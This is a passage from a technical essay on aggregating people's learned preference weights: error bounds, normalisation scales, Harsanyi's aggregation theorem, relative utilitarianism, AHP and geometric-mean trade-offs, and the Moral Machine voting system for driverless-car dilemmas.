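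The first depends on the number of people. The squared length of the sum of the m true vectors is m, the total of their own squared lengths, plus a contribution from each pair of people. That contribution is twice the sum, over all objectives, of the product of the two people's weights. If no weights are negative, no contribution is negative, so the sum has a length of at least √m. L is that length divided by m, so it is at least 1/√m. It equals 1/√m when every person cares about a single objective and no two people share one.

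The number of objectives, d, also limits how short the mean weight vector can be. If a person's weights are non-negative and form a vector of length 1, each weight is between 0 and 1, so it is at least as large as its square. The squares add up to 1, so each person's weights add up to at least 1, and so do the mean weights. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the mean weights add up to at most √d × L, where L is the length of the mean vector. So L is at least 1/√d, however many people there are.

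With 26 people and six objectives, the second limit is tighter. L is at least 0.41, so the group's direction is at most 7 degrees off. The actual limit is probably lower, because the published means and standard deviations suggest that the mean vector is about 83% as long as a typical respondent's, and an L of 0.83 gives a limit of 3.5 degrees.

With only two objectives and no negative weights, disagreement between people can't magnify the error. If everyone's vector turns three degrees in the same direction, the mean also turns three degrees, and if some vectors turn less, the mean still can't turn more than three.

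Negative weights remove the protection. If Ruth wants more night buses and Omar wants fewer, their weights of 1 and −1 average to zero. The learned mean is then entirely error and could point in any direction. This can happen in an evenly split group of any size. It is a real possibility with the reward models of language models, whose weights can have either sign.

The limit on regret still holds, because it doesn't depend on L. When the mean vector is very short, all the options have nearly the same average utility, so picking the wrong one lowers that average only slightly. The choice may still matter a great deal to Ruth and Omar, since chance measurement error determines which of them gets their preferred option. Rescaling the mean to length 1 before using it multiplies the error by roughly 1/L.

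### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

All these limits are for the worst case, in which everyone's errors point the same way. If the errors are independent and have mean zero, most of the error cancels. The expected squared length of the average error is then the sum of the individual errors' expected squared lengths divided by m², which is at most ε²/m. So the typical error of the mean is about ε/√m or less. For 26 people and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.01, a fifth of the worst-case limit, though the actual error can be larger.

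Suppose that in the bus example the program instead wrongly gives Ruth a weight of 0.05 on coverage and Omar 0.05 on punctuality, and gets Nadia's weights right. Ruth's and Omar's vectors are as wrong as before, but the direction of the mean changes by only a tenth of a degree, and the town correctly picks timetable E.

Averaging removes nothing from an error that everybody shares. If each person's error is a shared part b plus an independent part of typical size s, the expected squared error of the mean is

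|b|² + s²/m

and adding people shrinks only the second term. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues find the same division in the regret itself when an analyst averages M simulated forecasts. One part of the regret comes from the simulator's bias and stays the same, and the other falls in proportion to 1/M.

The mistake about seats was a shared one, and it is easy to make. When a program rules out negative weights, as the heart study's does, any error in the weight on an objective nobody cares about must be upwards. The study's cutting phase also always picks a point where every weight is above zero. This could explain some of the mean weight of 0.04 on distance in the October results, though the effect is small if the guarantee holds. The questionnaire could also cause a shared error. The screenshot in the paper has life years in the top row, and if the order was the same for everyone and the top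 row attracts more attention, every respondent's weights would lean towards life years.

The guarantee also covers only the mean of the people who answered. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance from their mean is 1 − L², which is about 0.31 if L is 0.83. If the 26 respondents were a random sample of a larger population, their true mean would typically be about 0.11 away from the population's. That is about twice the guaranteed limit of 0.05 and about eleven times the 0.01 that independent errors would leave. The respondents were not a random sample, so the real gap may be larger, and asking each of them more questions wouldn't narrow it.

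### When the answers don't fit the model

The guarantee assumes that people answer truthfully and consistently and that their preferences are linear. If someone exaggerates, the learned vector is within 0.05 of the exaggerated weights, which may be far from the true ones.

Errors from inconsistent answers can grow in the sieving phase, because each discard rests on a combination of earlier answers, each scaled by a multiplier. If every answer can be wrong by up to δ, the conclusion can be wrong by up to δ times the sum of the multipliers. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore analyse a version that caps this sum at a number B. They prove that any candidate this version discards is better than the favourite by at most Bδ plus a small tolerance. However, the cap may make the program discard fewer candidates in each round, so the proven limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed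 to apply.

In the study's settings, B is 4. With a margin δ of 0.01, a single discard could lower utility by 0.04. For vectors of length 1, the loss is half the squared distance, so this seemingly small loss corresponds to a distance of 0.28 and an angle of 16 degrees. Because of this squared relationship, quite different weights give almost the same utility near the best profile, and even slight noise can hide the difference, which makes high accuracy hard to achieve in general. This fits with the errors of up to about 0.35 in the noisy simulations.

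Ge and colleagues handle random mistakes by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer. This takes many repetitions when two options are close, which is where precision matters. Suppose one option leads by 0.022, about the smallest lead their method has to detect with six objectives and a target error of 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 0.1, a person picks the better option only 55% of the time, and it would take more than 200 repetitions for the majority to be right with 95% probability. For the group's weights, asking more people can replace repeating questions, provided their mistakes are independent. Even if each person's weights were off by 0.35, the error in the mean of 26 people's weights would typically be only 0.07.

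The heart study's test questions allow a rough check of the assumptions. If the test profiles had length 1, like the others in the study, any two were at most 1.41 apart, and the learned weights could misjudge the gap between them by at most 0.05 × 1.41, or 0.07. With truthful, consistent answers and linear preferences, every clear preference should therefore agree with the learned weights to within a tolerance of 0.1. Excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers, 93.6% did, so about one clear preference in sixteen conflicts with at least one of the assumptions. With no tolerance, the learned weights mispredicted one in five, whereas an error of three degrees should reverse only a few per cent of random comparisons.

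Some of the misses are probably answers that the respondents would not have repeated. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six of the questions appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Changes were more common when the choice was difficult and among people who took many factors into account.

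Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable, the importance of the factors shifted considerably between sessions. Such a person may have no single true vector for the learned one to be close to. The more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, possibly because their views became clearer or because they got tired. If tiredness has the same effect within a 40-question interview, it would push people towards their own top priority. In the heart study, that priority would often have been life years, so averaging people's weights would not cancel these errors.

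*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) suggests that answers can also be unreliable because a person has conflicting priorities and no settled way of trading them off. One example is a choice between saving one's mother and saving a thousand strangers. If such a person has to pick, the answer may come from a rule of thumb, a habitual bias or chance. In simulations with linear priorities, a learning program that didn't allow for this lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and only a little on others. Letting people say they were undecided, and using those answers, could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

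The heart study's program treats "too close to call" as a sign of nearly equal utility, but a respondent who feels torn between more life years and a fairer system may not mean that. The program would then converge on precise weights for a trade-off the respondent never managed to make.

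## Choosing a common scale: how normalisation decides whose preferences count for more

A person's choices reveal only the ratios between their weights, however accurately a program learns them. Someone has to decide how long to make each person's weight vector before averaging, and in the bus example, doubling Omar's weights changed the town's timetable. The most famous argument for adding up utilities doesn't help with that decision.

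### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), based the argument on a theorem about lotteries, such as a coin toss between timetables A and B. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, we can give every outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are *von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities*, after the founders of game theory. Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group has such preferences, that the group has them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that

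group utility of x = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₘuₘ(x) + b

where b and the coefficients a₁ to aₘ are constants. So far, a coefficient could be zero or even negative. As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a stronger Pareto condition makes them all positive: the group must prefer x to y whenever somebody does and nobody prefers y.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that the algebra also works without lotteries, as long as utilities are linear and any mixture of two options is itself an option. The theorem therefore applies to outcome profiles and weight vectors. Suppose the town cares about seats although neither Ruth nor Omar does. Both residents would then be indifferent between two timetables that differ only in seats, but the town would not be. This violates the condition, so the town's weight on seats must be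 zero. By the same reasoning, the town's weight vector must be a linear combination of Ruth's and Omar's.

The stronger condition narrows the range further. Ruth's original weights on punctuality and coverage were (0.8, 0.2) and Omar's were (0.3, 0.7). If the town used (0.9, 0.1), it would reject a change that lowers punctuality by one point and raises coverage by five, because −0.9 + 0.5 is negative. Yet both people would gain from this change, Ruth by 0.2 and Omar by 3.2. To avoid all such cases, the town's weight on punctuality has to lie between 0.3 and 0.8.

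The theorem goes no further than that. The weights (0.79, 0.21) satisfy Pareto, although they are 98% Ruth's and 2% Omar's.

### Why equal coefficients don't settle the matter

A sum of utilities can be lopsided even when every coefficient is 1, because anyone can first multiply Omar's utility by 0.02 and Ruth's by 0.98 and get the same lopsided objective. Mongin objects that rescaling people's utilities separately needs an axiom to justify it, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contain one.

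D'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal coefficients by adding an axiom called *anonymity*, under which the group is indifferent if two people swap utility levels. Their rule has to work for many possible utility functions, so the coefficients can't depend on the ones people actually have. However, the rule takes the utility numbers as given, so doubling Omar's numbers still doubles his influence.

We could also require that such a doubling makes no difference. Mongin proves that if the group ranks each pair of options using only people's utilities for that pair, the only rule left that respects Pareto is a dictatorship. This is the VNM counterpart of Sen's 1970 result. To see why, suppose Ruth and Omar both have fixed positive coefficients and disagree about two timetables. Multiplying the loser's utility by a large enough number reverses the decision, so the rule can ignore the scale only if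 one of them has no influence.

A comparison between people is therefore unavoidable, and Harsanyi's assumptions already contain one. The philosopher John Broome finds it in the requirement that the group can rank every pair of options, since some options are better for Ruth and worse for Omar. Mongin thinks other assumptions also contribute, but agrees that Harsanyi assumed comparisons are possible and derived only their utilitarian form.

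### When the group nearly respects Pareto

Real groups may not follow unanimous preferences perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the violations are small. Suppose that whenever everyone likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility for x is at most t lower than its utility for y. Then some weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, is within t/2 of the group's utility for every option. The converse also holds.

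In the town with three residents, for example, the learned mean weights included 0.05 for seats, which nobody cared about, so two timetables that every resident rated equally could differ by up to 0.05 in the town's score. If we replace the seats term with a constant of 0.025, the result is always within 0.025 of the town's score. The limit is t/2 instead of t because the constant is halfway between the seats term's lowest value, 0, and its highest, 0.05.

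The result supports the form of the group's objective, but it doesn't help us choose the coefficients. Nascimento points out that it holds however we scale the individual utilities. If we multiply Omar's utilities by ten, his coefficient becomes ten times smaller.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi believed that he had justified utilitarianism. Sen disagreed, and *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) sets out the objection in detail. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi gave no independent reason to think that VNM utilities, which predict people's choices between lotteries, measure it. The economist John Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991. The VNM axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers, so a utility function with a different curve represents the same preferences just as well. If the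 group uses that function instead, its objective is no longer a plain sum.

Suppose a person's well-being is the square of their VNM utility. People still prefer outcomes that give them more well-being. But a group that adds up VNM utilities is adding up square roots of well-being, so a given gain in well-being counts for more if it goes to someone who is badly off, which is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism.

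In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that there may be no fact about whether well-being is the VNM utility or its square. Greaves tentatively holds that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" and "happiness" did not refer to one exact quantity. On this view, the dispute is about what "well-being" means, and Harsanyi was free to propose a precise scale and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale.

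Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply is mathematical. They start with a traditional utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by the sum of everyone's well-being. They assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the extended ranking adds up VNM utilities, each multiplied by a coefficient. For outcomes without risk, it must also agree with the sum of well-being. If s₁ to sₘ are people's levels of well-being, there must be increasing functions such that

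f(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₘ(sₘ)

If people's well-being can vary independently enough, only straight lines with the same slope satisfy this equation. VNM utility is then a linear function of well-being, which rules out the square. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must also maximise a weighted sum of well-being. A critic can still deny that the utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in this way, and a prioritarian would have no reason to start from that ranking.

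In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse, in a reply, identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he argues that it does not vindicate Harsanyi.

Because respondents in the heart study were rating policies, the size of the coefficients matters more there than the meaning of well-being, and none of these replies determines that size. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they do not derive equal coefficients, and Greaves sets aside comparisons between people.

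### Four scales, one example

Normalisation fills this gap, and the usual methods can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana cares only about the first of two objectives, with weights (1, 0), while Ben cares equally about both, with weights (0.5, 0.5). They must choose between options P, Q and R, which have the profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.72, 0.72) respectively. Besides the three scales introduced so far, an analyst might set each person's largest weight to 1.

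| Scale | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Share of group weight on the first objective | Average score of P | Average score of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-one | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 75% | 0.75 | 0.72 | P |
| Unit-length | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 71% | 0.85 | 0.87 | R |
| Largest weight is 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 67% | 1.00 | 1.08 | R |
| Range | (1, 0) | (2.27, 2.27) | 59% | 0.50 | 0.86 | R |

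Range scaling also subtracts 2.27 from each of Ben's scores, so his worst options, P and Q, score 0 and R scores 1. Q never comes close to winning. R beats P whenever the first objective has less than 72% of the group's weight, and the first objective has more than 72% only under sum-to-one scaling.

Ana's vector is the same in every row, so the choice of scale changes only how much Ben counts. Unit-length scaling gives more total weight to people who spread their concern. With six objectives, the weights of someone who cares equally about all of them add up to √6, or about 2.45, while those of someone who cares about only one add up to 1. Scaling each person's largest weight to 1 instead makes these totals 6 and 1.

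Which scale is fair? It helps to notice that with non-negative weights, the first three are all range scaling in disguise, each for a different imaginary set of options:

- Sum-to-one scaling gives everyone the same utility gain from moving from the worst score on every objective to the best score on every objective.
- Unit-length scaling does so for the move from the all-zero profile to the person's favourite among the profiles of length 1.
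- Setting the largest weight to 1 does so for the move from the all-zero profile to a perfect score on whichever single objective the person values most.

The choice between them therefore depends on what we think people should have an equal stake in. Sum-to-one scaling is the easiest to defend to the public, because it is like giving each person 100 points to divide between the objectives. Unit-length scaling makes the geometry simpler, but few people would measure how much is at stake by the length of a profile.

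All three also depend on how the analyst measures the objectives. Suppose the analyst measures the second objective in units half as large, so that 0.72 becomes 1.44. Ben's weights must now be in the ratio 2 to 1 to express the same preferences, and sum-to-one scaling makes them (0.67, 0.33). The group's weights become (0.83, 0.17), so P scores 0.833 and R scores 0.840. R now wins even under sum-to-one scaling, although neither the options nor anyone's preferences have changed.

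The heart study had to choose a scale for waitlist survival, and it used 50% to 100%. If the scale ran from 0% to 100%, each respondent's weight on survival would double before normalisation. Dividing by the larger total would then reduce the influence of the respondents who care most about survival. Range scaling on the actual options avoids this problem, because people's best and worst options stay the same in any units.

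### Averaging before or after rescaling

The heart study uses two of these scales. Its proof that the mean maximises average utility applies to unit-length vectors, but its published weights add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled before or after averaging.

For Ana and Ben, the outcome depends on whether we average or rescale first. If we average their unit-length vectors, we get (0.854, 0.354), which becomes (0.707, 0.293) when rescaled to add up to 1, and R wins. If we rescale each person's vector before averaging, we get (0.75, 0.25), and P wins. In the first procedure, Ben counts √2 times as much as Ana, and the final rescaling doesn't undo this because it changes only the length of the group's vector.

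The published table also gives the standard deviation of the respondents' weights, which suggests that the researchers rescaled each respondent's vector before averaging. In that case, the mean they report maximises the sum of utilities with sum-to-one weights, not the sum in their proof. Zilberstein and colleagues mention that the same aggregation would work with sum-to-one weights throughout. The mathematics is the same, but the change of scale may change the group's choice.

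We can use a triangle to see why switching scales, in either direction, can multiply the error bound by up to √d. Its corners are the origin and the tips of a person's true and learned sum-to-one vectors. These vectors have lengths r and s, the angle between them is θ, and the distance between their tips is D. After we stretch both vectors to length 1, the distance between their tips is E.

To go from sum-to-one to unit-length scaling, rewrite the law of cosines as

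D² = (r − s)² + r × s × E²

The first term on the right is never negative, so E² is at most D² / (r × s). A vector of non-negative weights that add up to 1 has length at least 1/√d, so r × s is at least 1/d, and E is at most √d × D.

For the other direction, calculate the triangle's area in two ways. It is half of r × s × sin θ, and also half of D × h, where h is the distance from the origin to the line through the two tips. Every point on this line has coordinates that add up to 1, so h is at least 1/√d. Neither r nor s is more than 1, and sin θ is at most E. Therefore

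D = r × s × sin θ / h ≤ √d × E

The heart study's sum-to-one limit of 0.122 is a worst case that only someone who cares about a single objective could reach. For small errors, the limit is roughly √d × r² × E. A respondent whose weights equalled the October averages would have an r of about 0.50, which gives a limit of about 0.03. Switching to sum-to-one weights makes the error smaller for such a person.

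### Relative utilitarianism

Economists use the name *relative utilitarianism* for range scaling followed by addition. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, explains their approach and extends it to groups whose members disagree about probabilities.

Their starting point is a condition from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group's ranking of any set of options to depend only on how people rank those options. Brandl gives an example in which Alice's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and h, and Bob's are 0, 1 and h. Neither person's ranking changes when h rises from 0.01 to 0.99, so Arrow's condition forces the group to put the third option in the same place in both cases. It would make more sense to put it last when h is 0.01 and first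 when h is 0.99.

Dhillon and Mertens replaced this condition with a weaker one, *independence of redundant alternatives*. An option is redundant if some other option, possibly a lottery, is exactly as good for every person. If people change their minds about a redundant option but it remains redundant, the group's ranking of the other options must stay the same. The condition fits range scaling well, because a redundant option can't be anybody's unique best or worst. If we instead gave everyone the same average utility over the listed options, listing an option twice could change the result.

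The other main axiom is *monotonicity*. If a group is indifferent between two options and a new member prefers one of them, the enlarged group must prefer it too. Brandl's proof shows how the axioms work together, provided that a group of one has its only member's preferences:

1. Monotonicity implies a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and makes each person's coefficient depend only on that person's own preferences.
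2. Independence of redundant alternatives prevents the coefficient from changing when the person's preferences change.
3. Anonymity makes everyone's coefficient the same.

Brandl also assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences and that nobody can impose their beliefs about probabilities on the group.

The main objection is that the result depends on which options are available. With only two options, everyone gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote. Ruth prefers timetable A and Omar prefers B, so the vote is tied. Suppose the bus company then adds a third timetable, either J or K. J has the profile (0.8, 0.1) and is worse than A on both objectives, while K has the profile (0.1, 0.7) and is worse than B on both.

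| Available timetables | A: Ruth + Omar | B: Ruth + Omar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |
| A, B and J | 1 + 0.60 = 1.60 | 0 + 1 = 1 | A |
| A, B and K | 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 | 0.59 + 1 = 1.59 | B |

Nobody would choose J or K, but whoever draws up the list can use them to decide the outcome. J becomes Omar's worst option, which shrinks the difference between A and B on his normalised scale. K does the same for Ruth. Independence of redundant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because no lottery between A and B gives Ruth and Omar the same utilities as J or K.

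A common reply is to fix the range once, over a broad set of outcomes instead of the current list. That stops the manipulation, but someone must then decide which outcomes belong in the set. If it includes having no buses at all, the residents who dread this most lose influence over every ordinary choice between timetables. The widest possible set runs from the worst score on every objective to the best, and using it is equivalent to sum-to-one scaling.

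Another reply is that some dependence on the available options is desirable. In the heart study, waitlist survival hardly varied between the policies. Under sum-to-one scaling, a respondent who puts 0.9 of their weight on survival and 0.1 on life years has a quarter as much influence over life years as someone who puts 0.4 on life years, and the weight they put on survival barely affects which policy is chosen. Range scaling would give them a full say in the choice between the available policies.

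The drawback of range scaling is that it gives people with very little at stake the same say as everyone else. If all the timetables suit Ben almost equally well, range scaling stretches his small differences until they look as large as anyone else's. Brandl acknowledges that the method simply assumes the gap between best and worst is equally large for everyone.

A defender of normalisation can answer that people's choices between options don't show that some people have more at stake than others, but other evidence might. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. These steps are difficult to measure, but if each counts as one unit for everybody, a person who can feel ten steps between the worst and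 best timetables has twice as much at stake as someone who can feel five.

### Counting consistent answers as strong preferences

Analysts who average fitted Bradley-Terry weights without rescaling them adopt a version of this idea by accident. When the noise σ is set to 1 for everybody, people who answer more consistently get longer weight vectors. One unit of utility is then the gap at which a person picks the better option about 73% of the time. Like Edgeworth's unit, this unit depends on how finely the person can tell options apart.

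Small differences in consistency can change the group's choice. If Ana and Ben start with sum-to-one weights and answer equally consistently, P wins. If Ana is less consistent, with a σ more than 1.27 times Ben's, then Ben's favourite, R, wins. Suppose Ben's σ is 0.1. When one option has a utility lead of 0.2 for him, he picks it 88% of the time. R wins if Ana picks her higher-utility option less than 83% of the time on a question with the same lead.

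One reason to leave the vectors unscaled is that their length may reflect how much people care. People who care deeply about an issue may think harder about it and answer more consistently, while someone with no real preference would answer almost at random and get a vector close to zero. Rescaling would stretch this vector to full length, even though its direction might be mostly noise. If people agree about the trade-offs but differ in how strongly they feel, rescaling also removes a difference that an analyst may want to keep.

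But consistency also depends on how tired people are, how well they understand the questions and how used they are to reading statistics. A doctor who compares survival rates at work would probably answer the heart study's questions more consistently than a patient, even though the patient has far more at stake. An analyst who wants strength of preference to count would do better to ask about it directly, for instance by having people rate how much they prefer one option to the other. People may use such ratings differently too, however.

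One possible compromise is to rescale the vectors but give less influence to those that are hardly distinguishable from noise. The analyst could defend this as a judgement about data quality, without claiming to measure how much anyone cares.

### Averaging trade-offs instead of weights

People often express priorities as rates of exchange, such as "one point of punctuality is worth four points of coverage". Averaging these rates leads to a contradiction. Suppose one resident thinks a point of punctuality is worth four points of coverage and another thinks it is worth a quarter of a point. The average is (4 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.125, so punctuality seems to be worth more than twice as much as coverage. If we instead ask how many points of punctuality a point of coverage is worth, the answers are 0.25 and 4. The average is again 2.125, so now coverage seems to be worth more than twice as much as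 punctuality.

This happens because averaging the rates in points of coverage is another hidden normalisation. It in effect sets everyone's weight on coverage to 1, which turns the residents' vectors into (4, 1) and (0.25, 1). The resident who cares less about coverage gets the longer vector and so more influence. Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem when it adds up the amounts people are willing to pay. It sets everyone's weight on a dollar to 1, so rich people, to whom a dollar matters less, count for more.

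The geometric mean avoids the contradiction. For two people, it is the square root of the product of their answers, here √(4 × 0.25) = 1, and the result is 1 in either direction. The group's rates also stay consistent when chained, so if its rate between punctuality and coverage is 2 and its rate between coverage and seats is 3, its rate between punctuality and seats is 6. The geometric mean needs no normalisation, because multiplying all of one person's weights by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged.

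The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, works with such ratios. The US transplant network used it to compare patient attributes for continuous distribution, in exercises open to anyone. In the standard method, a participant rates how much more important one attribute is than another, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. The ratings form a square table, and its main eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1, gives the participant's weights. These weights reproduce every ratio exactly if the ratings are perfectly consistent, and otherwise approximate them.

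A group that uses AHP usually takes the geometric mean of its members' ratings for each pair of attributes, then calculates one set of weights from the combined table. János Aczél and Saaty showed in 1983 that, under a few natural conditions, only the geometric mean gives reciprocal results when the comparison is reversed. The group can also calculate each member's weights first and average those, but then it must again choose between an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

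The geometric mean has two serious drawbacks as a replacement for the mean rule. First, if one person gives an objective no weight, the group's weight on it is zero, however much everyone else cares about it. Ana would cancel Ben's concern for the second objective, and P would win. AHP avoids this only because its ratings stop at 9.

Second, the geometric mean can violate Pareto. Suppose one resident weighs punctuality, coverage and seats in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1 and another in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9. The geometric means are all 3, so the group weighs the three objectives equally. Both residents favour a change that removes three points of coverage and adds one point each of punctuality and seats, since 9 − 9 + 1 and 1 − 9 + 9 are both positive. But the group rejects it, because 1 − 3 + 1 is negative. Harsanyi's theorem implies that such a case must exist, because no weighted sum of the two residents'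 vectors gives equal weights.

Vincent Conitzer, Markus Brill and Rupert Freeman studied trade-offs of this kind in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015). One of their examples asks how many bags of landfill waste are as bad for society as using a gallon of petrol. One might take the median answer for each pair of activities, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but the medians can contradict each other. Suppose three people compare a gallon of petrol, a bag of waste and a cleared patch of forest:

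| | Petrol ÷ waste | Waste ÷ forest | Petrol ÷ forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each person is consistent, but the medians are not, because they make petrol as bad as waste and waste as bad as clearing forest, yet petrol twice as bad as clearing forest.

In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (2016), Conitzer, Freeman, Brill and Yuqian Li proposed choosing the consistent set of trade-offs closest to people's answers. They measured distance as the difference between logarithms, so that 4 and 0.25 are equally far from 1, and added up the distances over all people and all pairs of activities. They supported this version with axioms. With only two activities, the rule reduces to the median. For the two residents who answered 4 and 0.25, every rate in between has the same total distance,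 so the rule needs a way to break ties. The geometric mean, which minimises the sum of the squared distances, gives exactly 1.

Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that future work could adapt these rules to their setting to give the group's objective properties other than maximum welfare. The heart study already provides the necessary input, since each respondent's learned weights imply a consistent set of trade-offs. But its respondents could give an objective a weight of zero, which makes some trade-offs infinite. An infinite trade-off has no usable logarithm, so anyone applying the rules to this study would first have to choose a smallest permitted weight.

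## The Moral Machine voting system: averaging 1.3 million people's models, and what happens to a minority

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab averaged the fitted weights of 1.3 million people to work out whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents the system as a proof of concept and defends it with a theorem about voting instead of an appeal to total utility. Later researchers objected that averaging gives minorities too little influence.

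### From 18 million answers to one weight vector

The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website that presented visitors with dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed. In one, the victims will be either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a doctor and a cat, or the car's passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. Each session had 13 such choices. The dataset has 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

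Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the number of each of 20 character types (such as a man, a pregnant woman or a dog), and the total number of victims. Negative weights are normal because most people want fewer deaths. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should count at all in deciding who lives.

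The system has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a weight vector to each person's choices.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of all the vectors.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the mean weights and choose the highest.

A car has only a split second to decide, so the system averages people's models in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues intended it only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what to do.

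For step 2, the researchers used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but has normally distributed noise. Someone whose utility for one outcome is 1 higher than for the other picks it 84% of the time. The researchers set the noise to the same size for everyone and averaged the vectors without rescaling them, so people who answered consistently had more influence.

Fourteen answers also can't determine 23 weights. Unless the questions overlap heavily, some weight vector will agree with all of a person's answers, whatever they are. There is then no finite best estimate, so the length of the person's vector depends on when the fitting program stops. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few for accurate models. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who predicted people's answers better by treating everyone's weights as draws from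 a common distribution.

### Swap-dominance

The mean weights also define a Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assigns a probability to each ranking of the outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate, so a ranking with a 5% probability counts as the ranking of 5% of the voters. They then need a voting rule, and well-known rules often disagree. They prove that the choice of rule hardly matters for this electorate.

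It relies on a relation called *swap-dominance*. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this example, A swap-dominates B because the left-hand figure is at least as large as the right-hand one in every row:

| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
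|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | B, A, C | 20% |
| A, C, B | 20% | B, C, A | 10% |
| C, A, B | 15% | C, B, A | 5% |

A voting rule respects swap-dominance if, whenever A swap-dominates B, B can win only when A wins too, possibly in a tie. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a rule does so if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and, when voters move a winner up, keeps it a winner and adds no new winners. Suppose such a rule made B a winner and A a loser in the table. If the surplus voters in each row (always 10% of the electorate) then exchange A and B in their rankings, B only rises and A only falls, so A must still lose. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats all options alike must now make A a winner. This contradiction shows that no such rule can make B win and A lose in the table.

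Many familiar rules meet the three conditions, including plurality (the option with the most first places wins), Copeland's rule (the option with the most head-to-head majorities wins) and the *Borda count*. In the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points to A's 2 and C's 1.

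Under the averaged model, an option's utility is its score under the mean weights plus random noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. If A has a higher score than B, any draw that puts A above B is at least as likely as the draw with their utilities swapped, so A swap-dominates B. The option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, and it wins or ties for first place under every voting rule that respects swap-dominance.

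Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result using two relations weaker than swap-dominance. Under the first, A dominates B if at least as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A. Under the second, A dominates B if, for every k, at least as many voters rank A in their top k as rank B there. They show that eight more rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Kemeny's and minimax, also pick the option with the highest score under common random models.

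Another practical advantage of the averaged model is that its winner doesn't change when losing options drop out, because each option's score is the same whatever else is available. With ordinary voters, a Borda winner can change. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of an electorate in which half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins, but if U and V become unavailable, Y wins.

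### What the theorem leaves out

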